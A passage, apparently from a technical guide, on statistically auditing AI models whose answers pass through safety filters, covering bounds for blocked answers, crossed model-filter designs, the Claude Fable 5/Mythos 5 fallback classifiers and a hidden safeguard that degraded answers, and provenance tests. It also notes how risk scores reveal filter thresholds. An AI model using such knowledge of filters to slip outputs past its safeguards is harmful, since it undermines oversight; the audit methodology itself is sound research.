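The ranges in the last row cover every possibility for the blocked answers. Model A's rate in this sample is 10.0% if none of its 60 blocked answers has the trait and 16.0% if all of them do. The two models' ranges overlap between 15% and 16%, so this sample can't show which model's answers had the trait more often. Model B's rate minus Model A's could be anywhere from −1 to +9 percentage points, or from about −4 to +12 after allowing for sampling error at the 95% level.

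Manski proposed bounds of this kind in 1989, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The width of each range equals the share of missing answers, which here is 6 and 4 percentage points. For average ratings on a scale from 1 to M, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives a width of (M − 1) times that share, so with a 6% block rate, the range for an average on a five-point harm scale is 0.24 wide. No narrower range is valid without further information or assumptions.

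Whether such bounds are useful depends on the block rate. The usual objection is that they are too cautious, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Cochran tried them for surveys in 1953 and gave them up for this reason. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), the safety layer of Google's Gemini refused to rate about 1.1% of items. Assuming the worst case for all missing ratings moved the main results by at most 1 to 3 points, although blocks were more common in categories relevant to the audit, such as nudity (about 4.8%). By contrast, a provider's filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts at the benchmark *EnigmaForge* (2026). The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through, but its average over all 600 could have been anywhere from about 0.02 to nearly 1.

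For the two models to have equal trait rates, at least 50 of Model A's 60 blocked answers must have the trait, even if none of Model B's do. An auditor can narrow the bounds by assuming that the trait is equally common in both models' blocked answers, which makes Model B's rate 3 to 5 points higher. That assumption could fail if the filter blocks the two models for different reasons. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the range, so that readers can see how far the conclusion depends on it. Filling in plausible values for the blocked answers would give a single figure, but *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022) warns that assumed distributions for missing data often lack a credible basis.

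### A two-sample test for arbitrary gaps

Zeng, Adams and Bodenham (2024), in *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data*, apply worst-case reasoning to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure behind Model Equality Testing. Their test, MMD-Miss, has three steps:

1. The auditor computes the smallest MMD that the two samples could have, whatever the missing values are.
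2. The auditor shuffles all the values, including the missing ones, into two new groups many times and computes the largest MMD that each shuffle could have.
3. The auditor counts how many of these largest values are at least as big as the value from step 1. The p-value is this count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one.

This p-value is never smaller than the one the complete data would have given with the same shuffles. The test's false-positive rate therefore stays at or below the chosen level, no matter why data are missing.

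Computing the limits is the difficult part. The test scores the similarity of two numbers x and y as exp(−β|x − y|), which lies between 0 and 1. Setting every unknown similarity to 0 or 1 would give valid limits, but ones too wide to use. Zeng and colleagues prove that when a missing number is compared with the observed ones, its effect is most extreme if it equals one of them or is infinitely far away, so the computer has only a short list of cases to check.

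In the first simulation, both samples came from the same normal distribution, but one lost 5% of its values from below the mean and the other lost 5% from above it. With 5,000 values in each sample, three common methods of handling missing values produced a false positive almost every time: dropping incomplete records, filling gaps with the mean, and filling them with randomly chosen observed values. With 500 values in each sample, their false-positive rates were above 25% when 5% of values were missing and above 75% when 10% were missing. The false-positive rate of MMD-Miss stayed within the 5% limit throughout.

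This protection reduces power. With 500 values in each sample, MMD-Miss reliably detected a shift of one standard deviation only when at most about 5% of the values were missing. For a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the limit was about 10%. Both shifts are large, with TVs of 0.38 and 0.55. In a test on images of handwritten digits with missing pixels, power fell from 100% when 10% of one sample was incomplete to zero at 15%. A version that replaces shuffling with a normal approximation kept 96% power at 20% but had none at 25%. Zeng and colleagues put the useful range at 5% to 10% missing. Above that range, the test may miss even a large difference, so a negative result is little evidence about whether the models differ.

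The simulations with normal data removed opposite ends of the two samples, but a fixed filter applies the same rule to both models. If the models are identical, dropping blocked answers from both does not raise the false-positive rate. MMD-Miss is therefore most useful when the auditor suspects that the filter differed between the samples, provided the filter blocked answers without rewriting any. In the worked example, MMD-Miss could not detect a difference from the trait alone, because the bounds allow the two rates to be equal.

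The test works on numbers, so the auditor has to convert each answer into one, such as its length or a rating. A block hides the whole answer, so the simulations with one number per record most closely resemble this case. In the simulations with 10 or 50 numbers per record, each incomplete record was missing only 30% of its numbers.

Refusal rates on ordinary prompts often stay within the useful range. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5 on Wikipedia text. Rates on risky prompts may fall far outside that range. *GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, excluded models from its main analysis because they refused too often, in some tasks more than 90% of the time. On such prompts, comparing refusal and block rates is likely to reveal more than analysing the few remaining answers.

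### Refusals, errors and retries

An auditor should record the model's own refusals separately from the filter's blocks, because an increase in refusals and an increase in blocks may reflect opposite changes in the model. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counts blocks by Azure's prompt filter as refusals but flags each one in the stored data, so other researchers can separate blocks from refusals later.

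An auditor cannot always tell a block from a refusal by the form of the response. The refusals in *GMP* were often empty responses, which an auditor could mistake for blocks. Searching for refusal phrases with software can also produce wrong counts. Kashif and colleagues first searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals written with a curly one. Correcting this raised the ratio of North Korean to American refusals in their second data set from 1.15 to 1.76. They also suggest a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer and then comply.

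Technical failures also need their own count. In *EnigmaForge*, 50 of GPT-6 Astra's 600 answers were missing because of transport errors, and the filter blocked none. Counting the missing answers as blocks would have given the model a block rate of 8.3%.

Retries distort the count too, because some filters give different results for the same text. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that a prompt filter run by the Chinese company Moonshot let a request through twice, then blocked the same request ten times in a row. Suppose the auditor's software resends each blocked prompt once and keeps only the final result. If each attempt is blocked independently, block rates of 6% and 4% become 0.36% and 0.16%, and detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 10,000 prompts per model instead of 1,900. Auditors can avoid this by logging every attempt.

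### Replaced, truncated and resampled answers

When an unlabelled fallback model replaces blocked answers, the auditor sees no gaps and cannot calculate the bounds unless the provider discloses the block rate b. If the trait appears in a share t of the visible answers, the underlying model's rate lies between t − b and t + b. The fallback's answers may account for up to b of t, and the hidden answers may add up to b. With t at 10.6% and b at 6%, the range is 4.6% to 16.6%, twice as wide as with a visible notice.

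A truncated answer is only partly missing. If the trait appeared in 25 of Model A's 60 blocked answers before the filter cut them off, the range for Model A narrows from 10.0–16.0% to 12.5–16.0%. To compare wording, the auditor can cut every answer from both models at the same early point, such as 50 tokens, so that only answers blocked before that point are missing. *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance* (2025) proposes a statistic that uses all available data instead of only the complete records.

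If a filter resamples until an answer passes, the auditor sees only the rate among permitted answers. If that rate is 10.6% and the number of attempts is secret, the underlying rate could be almost anything. If the provider discloses that 1,000 answers to one prompt took 1,064 attempts, the pass rate is about 94% and the underlying rate is again between 10.0% and 16.0%.

### Information that narrows the bounds

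Even a simple flag helps if it separates outputs the filter blocked from those missing for other reasons. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which estimates HIV prevalence in Malawi, treats results lost through careless data collection or a move to another area as unrelated to HIV status. This narrows the bounds on prevalence, and narrows them more when more results are missing for these reasons. An auditor could treat answers lost to network faults in the same way.

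The category assigned to a blocked answer can sometimes rule out the trait in that answer. If categories ruled out the trait in at least 11 of Model A's 60 blocked answers, Model A's highest possible rate would fall to 14.9% or lower, below Model B's lowest possible rate of 15.0%. The ranges would no longer overlap, but sampling error would still leave it uncertain which model has the higher rate.

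The auditor can use the filter's risk score to raise the lower limit. Suppose the trait appears in 30% of Model A's answers that score just below the blocking threshold. If the auditor assumes that the trait is at least as common above the threshold, at least 18 of the 60 blocked answers should have it, and the lower limit rises from 10.0% to 11.8%. The auditor can check whether the trait becomes more common as scores rise among the answers that passed, but not whether this pattern continues above the threshold.

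The most direct remedy is to read some of the blocked answers. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors could require a vendor's classifier to answer every input with at least a small agreed probability. For a safety filter, that would release harmful text, so it is more practical for the auditor to review a random sample confidentially, if the provider grants access to its records. In the worked example, each answer the auditor reads narrows the range by 0.1 points, and a random sample also lets the auditor estimate the rest.

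## Telling a change of model from a change of filter

The tests described so far assume that the filter did not change between the two sets of answers. If the filter may have changed too, an auditor needs measurements in which only the model or only the filter differs.

### Varying the model and the filter separately

In a *crossed design*, the auditor measures each model with and without the filter, or behind each of two filters. This table shows invented scores for the percentage of tasks each model solved.

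| | No filter | Filter | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| New model | 70 | 58 | −12 |
| Effect of the model | +10 | +4 | |

The new model scores 7 points higher on average across the two columns, and the filter lowers scores by an average of 9 points across the two rows. The *interaction* is the model effect with the filter minus the model effect without it, 4 − 10 = −6. Subtracting the two filter effects gives the same number. The filter therefore hides 6 points of the new model's 10-point advantage.

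An auditor who measured only the old model without the filter and the new model with it would see a fall from 60 to 58 and might conclude that the new model was slightly worse.

A filter can produce an interaction even if it treats both models the same way. A filter that blocks one in ten of each model's correct answers would reduce scores of 60 and 70 to 54 and 63. That is an interaction of −1 point, although both models lose the same proportion. Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects. If each of the four scores has a standard error of s, the standard error is s for the average effects and 2s for the interaction, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many answers.

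Often one of the four scores is missing. Suppose nobody outside the company can use the new model unfiltered, so the auditor does not know that its unfiltered score is 70. Assuming that the filter lowers both models' scores by 6 points gives an estimate of 64, which is too low. If the filter only blocks answers, and the auditor counts every block as a failure, the worst-case bounds used earlier for blocked answers are safer. With 15% of tasks blocked, the unfiltered score lies between 58 and 73.

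Even without the two unfiltered scores, the auditor can tell whether the models differ behind a fixed filter by comparing 54 with 58.

An auditor who suspects that the filter has changed can use a second model as a control. On a service such as Azure, where one filtering system covers many models, the auditor can send the same prompts to the model under test and to another that has supposedly not changed. If the block rate rises from 5% to 8% for the first and from 4% to 7% for the second, a new filter is the simplest explanation. If it rises only for the first, a new model is more likely. This assumes that a new filter would affect both models about equally and that the provider did not also change the control model.

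### One model released under two names

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a documented case of one model behind different filters. Their *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with the same underlying weights, released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend critical software and infrastructure.

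Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the service notified the user. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5.

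These classifiers can act before Fable 5 has written anything. But some refusals occur partway through an answer, according to Anthropic's documentation, so two models given the same task can trigger refusals at different rates.

A fourth safeguard was invisible at first. It covered work on building advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. According to the original system card, quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 would keep answering such requests but less effectively. The methods included rewriting the prompt, adding steering vectors, and *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which trains a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

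A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about three affected ones, so an auditor using broad prompts would almost certainly have missed the safeguard. An auditor who asked about training systems might have noticed weaker answers, but could easily have attributed them to a weaker model. In a sense that would have been right, because fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the answer. A safeguard like this blurs the distinction between model and filter that the crossed design depends on.

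After criticism from users, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard within 48 hours. The card's changelog for June 11 describes the new version, which visibly hands flagged requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do.

Anthropic later suspended access to both models. Fable 5 returned in July with a new cybersecurity classifier, and the company updated the biology classifier in August. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, another pair with identical weights. Anyone who tested "Claude Fable" over the summer was therefore testing several different deployed systems.

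### What independent testers measured

Outsiders could not test Mythos 5, so they could not compare the model with and without its cybersecurity safeguards. They could only choose how to score the requests that Fable 5 did not answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the choices they made in June.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9 points. That score includes answers from Opus 4.8, which was the fallback on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions.

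Vals AI, another testing company, published scores for Fable 5 both with the fallback and with every refusal counted as a failure. The model's score on the company's overall index was almost the same either way, 75.1% with the fallback and 74.9% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.2% to 55.6% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. *Claude Fable 5* (Vals AI, 2026) reports that the fallback mainly affected GPQA and three other benchmarks.

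If Vals AI produced the two GPQA scores by scoring the same set of answers in two ways, Opus 4.8 must have answered 37.6% of all the questions correctly. The classifiers therefore flagged at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.6% correctly without help. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it did answer was between 89% and 100%. Neither score shows how well it would have done on the flagged questions.

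Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer tasks, separated the results by which model had done the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it completed alone, close to 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well above 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0% for both groups combined.

Those figures do not fit together as a weighted average. The testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, but giving the lower rate 35% of the weight would produce a score of 21.0%. A score of 22.0% implies a weight of about 15%. The percentages probably use different definitions of an affected task, since Opus 4.8 sometimes took over partway through. To check such results, an auditor needs the number of tasks in each group as well as the percentages.

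Testers can find out and record which model answered, but they may have to look for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, logged each switch between models separately from the answer. According to Anthropic, the API gives the same stop reason for classifier blocks and the model's own refusals, but a second field identifies the classifier that caused a block. Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can run Fable 5 with or without the fallback to another model, which only a classifier block triggers.

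### Why a mixed score cannot be undone

When a fallback model answers some tasks, the observed score S is a mixture:

S = (1 − d) × A₁ + d × B₂

Here d is the share of tasks that the classifiers divert, A₁ is the main model's success rate on the tasks it keeps, and B₂ is the fallback's success rate on the diverted tasks. The main model's score without a filter would be

(1 − d) × A₁ + d × A₂

where A₂ is its success rate on the diverted tasks. Nobody observes A₂, because the main model never finishes those tasks.

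Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to show how much this matters. The company ran the September model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and reported how many tasks the fallbacks had assisted. The percentages in the table come from Vals AI, and the rest is calculated from them.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks assisted by a fallback | 23 of 267 | 195 of 262 |
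| Score with fallback | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Score with assisted tasks as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Success on unassisted tasks | 211 of 244 (86%) | 28 of 67 (42%) |
| Success on assisted tasks | 16 of 23 (70%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |
| Possible score for Fable 5.1 alone | 79.0–87.6% | 10.7–85.1% |

The range in the last row runs from the score if every assisted task failed to the score if every one succeeded. It is narrow enough to be useful on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it covers almost every possible score on SRE Bench.

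The classifiers divert tasks by subject, so filling the gap with the fallback model's published average, or with the main model's success rate on the tasks it kept, would wrongly assume that the diverted tasks are typical. The 42% and 16% on SRE Bench also do not show that the fallback models are weaker, because the diverted tasks may have been harder.

The mixture also complicates comparisons over time. Fable 5 scored 80.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June with Opus 4.8 as its fallback, and Fable 5.1 scored 85.0% in September with Opus 5 also available. The model, the safeguards and the fallback had all changed, so any of them could have contributed to the gain.

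### The drop in scores after July

When Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it had become less capable. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports before-and-after results from the company's benchmarks. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, the software benchmark.

| Mercor benchmark | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, overall | about 65.5% | 54.8% |
| – Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
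| – Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the loss was in Observability, which tests debugging from records that running software produces. APEX-Agents, which covers professional services work, hardly changed. Mercor attributes the drop to the new cybersecurity classifier, which flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sends them to Opus 4.8.

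The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. A generally weaker model would probably have done worse on both benchmarks, but retraining could also have damaged debugging alone. Counting the tasks that Opus 4.8 answered in each round would test the explanation more directly. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that a rerun by another tester, BridgeBench, found the classifier sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The post also says that the weights had not changed, which a rerun cannot establish.

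The size of the drop does not show how many tasks the classifier diverted. If the diverted tasks were typical, the July score would be a weighted average of 65.5% and 45.3%, and Opus 4.8 would have handled about 53% of the tasks. But if the classifier diverted only tasks that Fable 5 could solve and Opus 4.8 could not, diverting 11% would have been enough to produce the same drop.

The tests gave different impressions of the safeguards partly because their tasks covered different subjects. The classifiers flagged nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. Even harmless prompts could trigger them, so an auditor cannot assume that an innocent prompt will pass a filter. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes a medical physicist who could not use the model because his work so often involves the word "nuclear".

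Longer tasks are also more likely to be flagged, because each request is another chance to trigger a classifier. If a classifier has an independent 2% chance of flagging each request, 64% of 50-request tasks will have at least one request flagged. Anthropic counted sessions while the testers counted tasks, so "less than 5%" and "about 35%" can both be correct.

An overall index can also hide a large effect in one subject, as the Vals Index did with GPQA. The fallback itself reduces the effect, because users who ask questions that Opus 4.8 answers equally well will notice little difference, however often the switch happens.

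### A crossed comparison with real scores

In September, Anthropic published scores for both configurations on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives all four scores for a crossed design.

| | Mythos (some safeguards relaxed) | Fable (full safeguards) | Effect of the safeguards |
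|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | 45% | 42.0% | −3 |
| Version 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | −5.1 |
| Effect of the new version | +15.9 | +13.8 | |

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 differ by 5.1 points, and the card lists standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for the individual scores. The difference between two scores has a larger standard error than either score. If both errors are 2 points, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points. The gap is then 1.8 standard errors wide (p ≈ 0.07), which falls short of the usual 0.05 threshold, although paddo considers the individual errors small enough to call the gap real.

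A more exact calculation uses the number of attempts, 660 for Mythos 5.1 and 990 for Fable 5.1. If every attempt is independent, the standard errors are 1.9 and 1.6 points, in line with the card. The gap is then 2.1 times its standard error of 2.5 points (p ≈ 0.04), so it only just passes the threshold. An auditor who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size would need about 1,460 attempts from each configuration.

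The attempts were not fully independent, because each configuration tried the same 66 tasks 10 or 15 times. The calculation overstates the noise for these 66 tasks, since some are probably solved almost always or almost never. But it may understate the noise for technical tasks in general, because the whole gap could come from a few tasks that happened to trigger a classifier. Scores for each task would help show whether it does.

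On the launch page, as quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The card counts such tasks as zero on two other benchmarks. Its description of Terminal-Bench 4.0 does not specify how they were scored, and paddo assumes that Opus 4.8 took over. If these tasks counted as zero, the safeguards would have had to stop only about 5% of attempts to produce the gap, but they must have intervened more often if Opus 4.8 solved some of them.

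The change of model is much clearer than the effect of the safeguards. Behind the full safeguards, the new version scored 13.8 points higher than the old one, about six standard errors, so an outsider with access only to Fable could easily have detected the upgrade. The interaction is −2.1 points with a standard error of about 3.5 (assuming Anthropic tested Mythos 5 as often as Mythos 5.1), so these scores do not show whether the safeguards lowered the new version's score more than the old one's.

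The comparison has two weaknesses. Mythos still has some safeguards, so the first column does not show an unfiltered model. The card also does not specify whether Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had the same version of the safeguards active. If the versions differed, the 13.8 points include the effect of a change of filter.

A fallback can also change how safe a model appears to be. In June, Anthropic expected Fable 5 to behave about as well as Mythos 5 in alignment tests, because the two share a model. For version 5.1, it tested both configurations on about 720 simulated conversations, in which one AI system plays the user and another scores the result. Fable 5.1 scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes the difference to the fallback models, which answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. An auditor who saw only the scores might have concluded that Anthropic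 had weakened the model's safety training.

That experiment varied both the classifiers and the fallback. Fable 5.1 ran with every classifier, and flagged conversations passed to fallback models. Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers, and flagged conversations stopped. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's slightly higher score for forbidden cyberattack help to the missing classifiers. A third run, with every classifier active but no fallback, would separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the fallback.

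### The same model on two websites

Anthropic disclosed that its two products share one model, but an auditor often knows only that two models share a name. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared models from the developer's own service with models of the same name elsewhere. It compared DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's website with DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and Meta AI Chat, Meta's chatbot based on Llama 4, with the openly available Llama 4 model.

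They put 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China to these four systems and four models from other companies. They then measured how far each system's answers departed from the rest in two ways:

- An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score was the average distance between one system's answer and the other systems' answers to the same question.
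- Another language model rated each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored. The score was the difference between a system's rating and the median rating of the others, and the researchers took the median of these differences over all questions.

DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own site differed significantly from the other systems on both measures, but the AWS version did not. As a control, Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked 100 questions about sensitive political issues in the United States. The two versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave nearly indistinguishable results on these questions, and neither stood out from the other models. Different sampling settings or a generally weaker model would probably have affected the results on both sets of questions, so neither is likely to explain the difference.

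The results for Meta were similar. On 50 questions about topics that might embarrass the company, Meta AI Chat stood out in nearly every category, while the open Llama 4 model did not.

These results show that the services behave differently on certain subjects, but not why. DeepSeek could have placed a filter in front of the model, given it special instructions, or used different weights on its own site. Any of these could produce evasive answers about China and ordinary answers about the United States. A shared name is weak evidence of shared weights, because DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases.

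In one of the paper's checks, Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned a small Llama model on varying mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's site and from Claude. The more DeepSeek answers the training data contained, the further the model departed from the other models, and the change was detectable after a single pass through the data. This shows that the measures are sensitive, but also that a change of weights, without any filter, can produce the pattern seen on DeepSeek's site.

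The tests compare each system with the group, not the two versions of DeepSeek-R1 with each other. So a significant result for one version and a non-significant result for the other do not prove that the two differ significantly, although a direct two-sample test could. Most of the comparison models came from Western companies, and the researchers note that a different group could have given different results.

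An auditor could narrow the explanations by also asking neutral questions, for example with KBF, the test based on obscure facts. If both versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same registered answers, DeepSeek would probably not be running an entirely different model on its own site. A filter, special instructions and narrow fine-tuning would all remain possible. A filter is more likely than a model to give identically worded evasive answers to many different questions, but this clue is not decisive, because a developer can train a model to use a standard refusal.

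### Finding the stage where a difference enters

An auditor who can see inside the system may be able to test each step separately. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, did this for MTikGuard, a published classifier that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. They wanted to know whether it treated videos in Vietnamese and English differently, and they looked at three stages:

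1. At the input, the system turns speech and on-screen text into one passage and keeps only the first 64 word pieces. The researchers compared how much of each video's text survived this limit.
2. Inside the classifier, one component represents the text and another represents the images. The researchers tested whether a video's language could be predicted from each representation better than chance.
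3. At the output, the researchers compared how often the classifier wrongly flagged safe videos and wrongly passed unsafe ones.

The differences were significant at the input and in the text component, but not in the final decisions. The 64-token limit cut more text from Vietnamese videos than from English ones because the system splits Vietnamese into more tokens.

The number of videos available at each stage helps explain the result. The first two stages could use all 790 test videos, but the rate of wrongly flagged videos can be calculated only from the 200 safe ones. The largest gap in that rate was between English videos and those whose language the software could not identify. The classifier wrongly flagged 4 of 46 English videos and 2 of 12 with no identified language. With so few videos, this 8-point gap is well within chance (p ≈ 0.59, Fisher's exact test).

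A difference at an early stage may not affect the outcome. Naturally, a component that reads text can distinguish Vietnamese from English, and the missing text may not have changed many decisions. The researchers also had to rebuild part of the system from its published description, so the original may behave somewhat differently.

The same approach could help distinguish a model change from a filter change. For each prompt, an auditor would record whether a classifier flagged it, what the underlying model wrote, what risk score the answer received, and what the user saw. If the two rounds first differ in the model's raw answers, the model or its instructions have changed. If the raw answers match but their risk scores differ, the filter has changed. In Mercor's case, the number of flagged debugging tasks in June and July would have been more informative than the final scores, because it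 takes every task into account, solved or not.

Subasi and Chudziak needed MTikGuard's intermediate records but not its weights. A user of a commercial service normally sees only the final answer and perhaps a label, so an auditor would have to ask the provider for those records.

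## Deciding what access to ask for behind the filter

An auditor cannot answer some questions about the underlying models from filtered text alone, however much of it they collect. They then have to ask the provider for further access, and each kind has a drawback for the provider. The table lists six kinds, starting with those that reveal least. Its last column gives a way to check that the auditor is examining the system the public uses.

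| Access | Question it settles | Cost or risk to the provider | Check against the deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the filter acted | How often does the filter act on each model's answers? | Small, though it helps people who probe the filter | Block rates should match those on an ordinary account |
| Category or risk score | Do the models differ in the kinds of answer blocked? | Shows where the filter's threshold lies | Scores of blocked answers should all be above the threshold, and the rest below it |
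| Token probabilities | How large is the difference, and does the model descend from a known one? | Makes the model easier to copy | Tokens should appear as often as their probabilities predict |
| Answers before filtering | What do the models write that users never see? | Puts harmful text in the auditor's hands | Answers that passed should match what users received |
| Model with the filter off | How do the models behave on tasks that the filter would interrupt? | Removes a safeguard during the test | Answers put back through the filter should resemble the public service's |
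| Weights | Do the models differ inside, even where their answers agree? | Theft or leaks of a valuable asset | The auditor's copy, behind the same filter, should behave like the service |

An easy request to make before any of these is for a description of how the parts of the service connect, which Cen and Alur call the model "skeleton". The auditor can learn from it whether a filter checks prompts or answers and whether a fallback model is in use, but not how the system behaves.

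### Notices, categories and scores

An auditor can use notices to measure a block rate, but only for the interventions that the provider chooses to announce. In Fable 5, Anthropic's original safeguard against requests about building language models came with no notice.

Learning the category of a blocked answer can help much more than learning only that it was blocked. In the four-answer example, naming a different category for each of the two blocked answers would cut the number of answers needed from about 10,500 back to about 410. Real categories each cover many different answers, so the gain would usually be smaller.

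A risk score for every answer, including those that pass the filter, can reveal changes that do not affect the block rate. For example, if the filter blocks scores above 0.8 and a new model raises the typical score from 0.2 to 0.4, the filter may still block nothing.

An auditor who can send text straight to the classifier can also use scores to check whether the filter has changed, by scoring the same 100 texts before and after the suspected change. The underlying model isn't involved, so a shift larger than the classifier's normal variation means the filter has changed. A provider may object that precise scores help people find text just below the threshold. It could round the scores or give them only to approved auditors.

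### Token probabilities

Probabilities can reduce the number of queries the auditor needs, from 20 million to about 10,000 in the earlier example of 100-token answers, if the auditor can also choose how an answer begins. Probabilities can also help establish a model's *provenance*, meaning which earlier model it came from.

Kim and Lee (*What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, ICML 2026) tested what an outsider can verify about a model's origin with one log-probability per token, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote. The outsider could not choose the prompts. Kim and Lee's score adds up these log-probabilities to compare the likelihoods of whole sequences, and it needs no training.

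They tested 182 model variants from six families and measured accuracy by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen descendant of the known model scores higher than a randomly chosen non-descendant. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC was 0.85 to 1.00, even though the non-descendants came from the same family as the descendants, which made them hard to tell apart.

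An AUROC of 0.85 still leaves many errors. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of non-descendants catches only about 43% of descendants. The score also could not identify which derivative a service was running, and it failed when the provider's standing instructions were adversarial. Kim and Lee conclude that such evidence suits triage but not enforcement.

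Their score stopped working without log-probabilities, but they note that texts can still be compared when the prompts are known. Most auditors write their own prompts, so they have this option. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* needed only black-box access to test more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Its method checked whether two models' outputs were more alike than those of unrelated models. Of the models it flagged, 90% to 95% were derived from the suspected parent, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derived models.

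A provider that is reluctant to release probabilities might agree to list the most likely tokens without them. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the two on 26 models. Comparing token lists gave an AUROC of 0.942 for recognising models from the same lineage, while comparing probabilities by their Hellinger affinity (1 − H²) gave only 0.765. Hellinger affinity is therefore a poor summary of the probabilities for this purpose, but the full probabilities are still at least as useful as the list, since the list can be made from them.

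A more demanding request is to supply both a prompt and an answer and receive the log-probability of every token in that answer. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) calls this grey-box access. It is particularly useful behind a filter because the auditor can measure how likely a model is to give a particular harmful answer without the model writing it. The auditor already has the text, so the provider releases nothing dangerous.

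The auditor can check reported probabilities by sending a harmless prompt many times and counting how often each token comes first. If the service reports a 30% chance for a token, about 120 of 400 answers should start with it, give or take 18. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the same kind of counting to estimate probabilities that a service does not report, with up to 16 samples for each opening.

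### Answers before filtering

Records of the model's answers before filtering let the auditor count what the filter hid instead of calculating worst-case bounds. They also let the auditor distinguish a change in the model from a change in the filter. Sharing these records requires the provider to disclose harmful text, so it may insist on conditions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of protection for confidential material: restricted programming interfaces, secure research environments and legal agreements.

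To check the records, the auditor can send prompts from an ordinary account, save the answers, and then request the records of the same queries. Every answer that passed the filter should match its record word for word. The auditor has no copy of the blocked answers to compare, but the provider could attach a *hash* of the original answer to each block notice. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and almost any change to the text changes the code. If the disclosed answer has a different hash, somebody has changed it since the notice was sent. A matching hash does not rule out that the recorded answer was false from the start.

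### Tests with the filter off

For long tasks, the auditor has to run the model with the filter off, not just read records of blocked answers. If the filter stops an attempt at its third step, the records don't show what the model would have done at the fourth.

The British institute AISI already tests models with safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute can disable developers' filters "as a trusted testing partner". OpenAI writes that AISI disabled the company's classifiers "to measure underlying capability". OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, as voluntary.

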